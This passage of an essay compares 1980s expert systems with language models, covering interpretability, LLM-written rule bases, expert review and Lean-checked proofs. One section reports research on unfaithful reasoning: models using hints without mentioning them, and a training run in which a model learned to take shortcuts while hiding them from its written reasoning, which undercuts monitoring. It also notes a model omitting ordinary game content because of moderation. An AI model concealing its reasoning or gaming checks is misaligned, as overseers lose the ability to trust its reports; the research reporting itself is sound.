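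*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that its method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. The researchers chose those prompts, so the share for everyday requests could well be lower. In the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they replaced parts of a smaller model with the readable features meant to explain them, and the resulting model predicted the same next word as the original about half the time. The maps the method produces also take as given which parts of the text the model attends to, so they leave a large part of its computation unexplained.

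In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made a small model easier to read by forcing nearly all of its weights to zero during training. They could then trace completely how the model closes a quotation in Python code. One part detects a quotation mark and whether it is single or double, and another copies that type to the end of the text. Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

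### When the model explains itself

Many language models write out their reasoning in plain English before they answer. This text resembles the trace that MYCIN kept, but MYCIN's trace recorded the rules its engine had run, whereas the written reasoning is generated by the same network that produces the answer. The reasoning can influence the answer, because the model takes it as input, but it may omit other things that influenced the answer.

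Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match how it computed the sum. It used one path to estimate the rough size of the total and another to work out the last digit. When they asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1's 39%. Both models are now old, and the hints were easy to use without mentioning them. On a harder task, a model may need to write down more of its working to succeed.

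Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by reading its reasoning would have thought it had improved a lot. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

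Developers who want to use a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour therefore have to avoid rewarding or penalising that reasoning during training, even when they dislike what it contains. Reasoning that mentions a shortcut is useful evidence that the model took one, but the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that it didn't, and weaker still if training has penalised such mentions.

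Language models are also good at giving the reasons that MYCIN's rules left out. Asked why doctors avoid tetracycline in small children, a current model will explain that the drug can stain developing teeth, and a physician can check that against a textbook. But the explanation may justify the advice without having played any part in producing it, so a physician who wants to know whether the model would make an exception for a dying child has to test it on such cases.

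## Using language models to write rules

A language model that can explain why doctors avoid tetracycline in small children can also write that rule in whatever notation an expert system needs. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán and Puente, 2026) proposes building whole expert systems this way, with a language model supplying the knowledge and a human expert correcting it.

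### From a topic to a Prolog file

Their program takes a topic and two limits, a breadth and a depth, which keep the model within a narrow field. With Plato as the topic, a breadth of 10 and a depth of 1, it works like this:

1. The program asks the model for up to ten concepts related to Plato and for the relations between them, with a short explanation of each relation.
2. It converts the reply into Prolog, a programming language that stores facts and rules and answers queries by backward chaining. The authorship of the *Republic*, for example, could become `written_by(the_republic, plato)`.
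3. It asks the same questions about each of the ten new concepts, then stops because it has reached the depth limit.
4. It removes duplicates, keeps the explanations as comments, and checks the syntax.
5. A human expert reads the file and corrects any errors, and users can then query it.

This takes 11 requests to the model and about 45 seconds, costs about 12 cents, and produces about 300 facts. A breadth of 30 and a depth of 2 would give about 25,000 facts in an hour for about $10.50. Cyc's staff needed a person-century to write about a million axioms by hand.

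Garrido-Merchán and Puente checked the facts in files on 25 topics from history, literature and philosophy, such as Kafka and the Cold War. They compared ten random lines from each file with encyclopedias and academic sources. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 248 of the 250 lines right, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 249. GPT-4.1 then wrote files on 25 other topics, and a Prolog system loaded all of them and answered a simple query on each.

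Only 36 of 76 facts matched Wikidata, a public database, and 26 seemed to contradict it. In 24 of those 26 cases, the fact was right and the look-up had gone wrong, for example by finding the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. So 60 of the 62 facts that could be checked were correct.

By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, two errors in 250 lines are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.5%. A file of 25,000 facts would probably contain about 200 errors and might contain 600. An expert who spent a minute on each line would need about ten working weeks to read them all. Garrido-Merchán and Puente did not measure how long the correction takes or how many errors it removes, although their case for reliability depends on that correction.

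They also did not measure coverage. They defined error to include missing facts as well as false ones, but estimated it by sampling lines the program had written, which cannot reveal missing facts.

According to the published algorithm, the files contain facts rather than rules. A line such as `implies(a, b)` only labels a pair of names, and Prolog will not infer b from a unless someone adds a rule for doing so. RULE200, by contrast, combined five conditions. The test queries also did not chain facts together, and chaining makes errors more likely. If each fact has a 99.2% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a conclusion that needs ten facts has about a 92% chance of being right.

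The choice of topics matters most. Encyclopedias cover Plato and the Cold War at length, so the answers appear many times in the public text that models are trained on, whereas PUFF's rules were not in any textbook.

### A model as the expert or as the interviewer

van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach (2025), in *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, tried replacing people at different stages. They interviewed human experts on the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons and put similar questions to ChatGPT, which stood in for an expert. From each kind of interview they built ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the things in a subject and how they relate. Either a person or the model did the building, so there were four combinations, and they compared the results with an ontology made by hand.

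Interviews with ChatGPT took about 10 minutes and interviews with people about 35, according to a reader's notes on *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*. People built better ontologies from the interviews than the model did, and captured more. Between 19% and 32% of the categories in the model's ontologies had not come up in the interview. Those categories may well have been correct, but nobody could trace their source. The model also left out a character's race, such as elf or dwarf, which is basic to the game. According to the notes, this was because of content moderation.

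van den Bent and colleagues recommend a mixture, with a language model as the expert and a person as the builder. The evidence for this is thin. They interviewed only two human experts, on one game, and used one model, and the journal rejected the paper partly for those reasons. Dungeons & Dragons also has published rulebooks, so the experiment does not show how a model would do as a stand-in for PUFF's lung specialist.

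One of the journal's reviewers suggested the reverse arrangement, with the model asking the questions. *LLMREI* (2025) had already tried this in interviews about what users want from a piece of software. About half of the model's questions depended strongly on what the user had just said, and raters thought it communicated slightly better than human interviewers. With a short prompt, the model drew out each requirement in at least one interview, but not necessarily all of them in the same one. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), however, describes current models' interviewing skills as limited and unbalanced, and proposes training them to choose when to clarify, probe or stop.

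### Running the rules, or fitting them into what exists

A program can check some generated rules by running them. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this with Soar, a long-established rule-based system for modelling human problem solving. The test was the water jug puzzle, in which a player has a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug and must end up with, say, exactly 1 litre in one of them. The shortest solution is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again, and top up the large one, which leaves 1 litre in the small jug.

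One language model wrote Soar rules from a plain-language description, and Soar ran them. Another model read the record of the run and suggested changes, and the cycle repeated. The best rules went into a library of examples for later attempts. The system produced working rules more than 86% of the time, and its solutions took about twice the minimum number of steps on average.

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, object that rules can run without error and still do the wrong thing. This matters less in the water jug problem, where anyone can see whether a jug holds 1 litre, than it would in rules about antibiotics. They propose instead checking new knowledge against an ontology of about 9,000 concepts, which took three decades to build.

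Their program requests new knowledge only when it finds a gap while analysing a text. In the experiment, it analysed a short instruction for replacing a fuse in a ship's power panel and flagged six unknown words, two words with a missing sense, and the phrase "power panel". One unknown word was "holder". The sentence "Insert the fuse into the holder" showed that a holder must be able to receive an object, so the language model, Claude 4.5, linked the word to the existing concept of a container and added that its function is to hold. The model proposed nine dictionary entries and two new concepts, all of which passed the checks.

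The checks can miss errors. The entry for "fuse" points to the concept of a circuit breaker, with some added constraints, but people reset a circuit breaker and have to replace a blown fuse, and the text was about replacing one. The new concept of a power panel then lists a circuit breaker among its parts, which passes because a device's parts must be physical objects and a circuit breaker is one. In this experiment the language model also checked its own entries. Nirenburg and colleagues present the work as a first test of viability and did not measure accuracy at scale.

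Lawmakers have already written legislation down as rules, but translating it into code still takes legal judgment. In 1986 researchers at Imperial College London published a Prolog version of much of the British Nationality Act 1981. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A natural translation gives the baby citizenship if Prolog cannot prove the contrary. But Prolog treats whatever is missing from its files as unproven, so the baby's status would depend on whether someone had entered the evidence. A language model can write that clause in seconds, but a lawyer still has to decide whether evidence missing from the files counts as "not shown".

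### Generated rules and expert judgement

The 2026 studies mostly compare generated rules with expert knowledge indirectly. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security specialists judged rules that language models had written to detect network intruders. In more than 70% of cases, they said they would not deploy the rule as it stood. The study does not show how often they would have rejected a colleague's rules, and MYCIN's evaluators rejected more than a third of the prescriptions of even the best-rated Stanford specialist.

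Two experts can also correct the same rules differently. *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote eight rules to guide a software optimisation task. Both experts approved six. One expert rewrote the remaining two and kept them, while the second marked two as uncertain and left them out. The two versions produced the same benchmark results. Across eight tasks, the method that used reviewed rules was among the best on seven, compared with six and five for two automated methods. The gain from expert review was therefore small and came mainly from avoiding occasional bad runs.

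*Plant Memory* (2026) directly compares hand-written rules with a language model, though on a different task, extracting facts about faults from maintenance records. When the model was allowed to override the rules, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 82.1% to 75.0%. The model had taken the label "preventive" literally and classified real wear as planned work, which removed 99 failures from the data. It did better where the rules gave no answer, filling 13 gaps correctly and four wrongly, so the final system uses it only in those cases. The records were synthetic, and the same people wrote the rules' vocabulary and the program that generated the records. This favours the rules, since real technicians invent abbreviations that no prepared vocabulary contains.

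*RuleChef* (2026) describes a tool with a similar division of work. A language model writes rules from examples, mostly as text patterns and short pieces of code, and people can edit them. In use, the system calls the model only if no rule applies and the user wants an answer anyway. The tool instructs the model to generalise instead of memorising and to limit the number of rules, because a model can overfit its examples, as ID3 did with the clerk's typing mistake.

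In *SynAct*, Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026) looked for where an expert's time would be most useful. They had a language model attempt each task eight times and found points where the attempts diverged. Suppose four attempts used one database table, four used another, and the two groups ended with different answers. Knowing the choice of table then removes one bit of uncertainty about the outcome. If all eight had ended with the same answer, knowing the table would remove none, and asking an expert about it would probably be a waste. ID3 uses the same calculation to choose its questions.

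The expert then wrote two to four lines of advice on the most consequential choices and described the mistake the advice would prevent. Accuracy on new tasks rose in all 16 combinations of task and model, by 11.7 percentage points on average. Giving the advice on every attempt made one weak model up to 17.6 points worse, so the system added it only after a failed attempt that showed the described mistake. Ripple-down rules limit an expert's correction in a similar way. The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger language model, Claude Opus, and the system relied on the test itself to determine when an attempt had succeeded. A company using the method would need another way to detect failures.

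### What gets faster and what stays slow

Language models remove most of the work of writing in a formal notation. GPT-4.1's 25 Prolog files loaded without errors, whereas Digital had to train people for about a year before they could maintain XCON. Models also reduce the problem of vocabulary, because they can already use the terms of most established subjects. MYCIN's engineers spent much of their time learning how specialists talked about infection. When the knowledge is in print, a model can produce thousands of statements in an hour.

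Unpublished knowledge is as hard to get as it was before language models. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes how a set of rules for detecting faults in the equipment of large buildings grew over seven years from 18 rules for three types of equipment to 118 rules for 16 types, a gain of about 14 a year. One engineer developed the rules, an administrator coded them, and a committee of two to eight people met every two weeks to refine the logic, even with published engineering guidelines to work from. A language model could have done the coding in an afternoon, but the committee would still have had to refine the logic.

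Validation also stays slow, and it becomes a larger share of the work as the number of rules grows. 25,000 facts can now be generated in an hour, but a person still has to read them to check them properly, unless a program can do the checking.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can check a language model's guesses. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 gives the right answer. Similarly, finding a proof may take years, but checking it is mechanical if the author has written out every step in a formal language. Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013, rejects a proof if any step does not follow. A language model can therefore guess freely, because Lean will reject any bad proof.

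Formal proofs used to be hard to produce because they took so much writing. They are usually much longer than the human versions, and a reader of the *Computational Complexity* blog put the ratio at around 1,000 for some recent work in complexity theory. The big Lean projects of a few years ago needed teams of volunteers. In September 2026, OpenAI had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and formalised its result in Lean. Lance Fortnow then wrote in the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves, because AI will generate it.

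Checked proofs also ease what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Mathematicians cannot personally verify every result they need, so they have tended to rely on people they know and journals they trust.

A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one its author meant. For example, suppose a theorem should cover cases where a − b is less than zero, but someone declares a and b as natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. No case meets the condition, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. One reader of Fortnow's post warned that people who do not know Lean do not know what they have formalised. Another thought a wrongly coded statement was more likely than a bug in Lean.

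OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows both halves of the work. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the hypothesis is false. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI published both its paper and the Lean proof.

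The next day Stefan Szeider of TU Wien posted a note, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that examined what Lean had verified. He wrote that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Lean could not have detected the difference, because it does not check the formal statement against the English version.

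Szeider also calculated how large an input must be before the method starts to help. On any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, the method tries every possibility. The theorem is true and important, but it will not speed up computation in practice. A proof checker checks only whether a proof is correct, so people also have to work out whether the result is useful.

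Reading formal statements takes far less time than reading proofs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how an internal model solved ten open problems and then formalised each argument in Lean. The release lists twelve main results, so, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a reader has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. The reader also has to check the definitions those statements use.

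Mathematics suits this arrangement because mathematicians agree on the rules of proof in advance, whereas physicians have no equivalent. A program can prove that a rule base never recommends two incompatible drugs, but showing that tetracycline stains teeth takes evidence from children. A commenter on John D. Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) makes a similar point about software. Formal verification shows that a program meets its specification, but the laborious human work is deciding what to specify. The commenter adds that when proofs take little effort, it is easier to try a specification, see what follows from it, and revise it.

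### Can the valuable abilities be written as rules?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no rule base can capture what makes language models worth having. The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that somebody could explain a language model fully.
2. A full explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
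3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts step 2.

Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

Step 4 is the weak point. The rule bases people have written, such as XCON's 6,200 rules, were weaker than language models, but the contradiction follows only if every possible rule base is weaker, including those nobody has written. In principle, a table of rules could match a model exactly, though it would be too large to store. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and inputs are ten words long from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs. Each could have its own readable rule ("if the input is this, the output is that").

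Cheng argues that size is not the only obstacle, because if-then rules come in separate pieces and so can never express quantities that vary smoothly and all depend on one another. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used, which depends on the earlier angle.

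This describes well why butchers cannot teach by dictation, but it does not establish the general claim. The pressure, volume and temperature of a gas also vary smoothly and depend on one another, and one short equation describes them well. A language model on a computer is not continuous, because it stores numbers to a limited precision and produces text one token at a time.

The conclusion also goes further than the five steps justify. If the steps were sound, they would show that some abilities cannot be written as rules, but not that those abilities are the valuable ones. A model's tendency to invent facts is just as hard to write as rules, while XCON's rules saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year.

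A more modest version of Cheng's claim holds up well. Nobody has written rules that recognise speech or hold a conversation as well as a trained network, despite decades of trying, and people now use language models mostly for work that rules handled badly. Garrido-Merchán and Puente's results are compatible with this, since a language model can write 25,000 facts about Plato into a file, but a system that has only those facts cannot discuss Plato with a student.

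The SynAct experiments are harder to reconcile with Cheng's stronger claim, because a few lines of plain English made the models considerably better at their tasks. The models evidently lacked some valuable knowledge that was easy to write down. However, the lines only worked because a language model could interpret them and apply them to cases their author had not seen, which an inference engine of the 1980s could not have done.

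Nobody can write out as rules how OpenAI's model found its method for 3-SAT, yet every step of the resulting machine-checked proof is explicit and anyone can check it. An expert system likewise needs only the resulting rules, so a hospital can use a rule about tetracycline from a model whose workings nobody understands, provided that somebody competent checks the rule.
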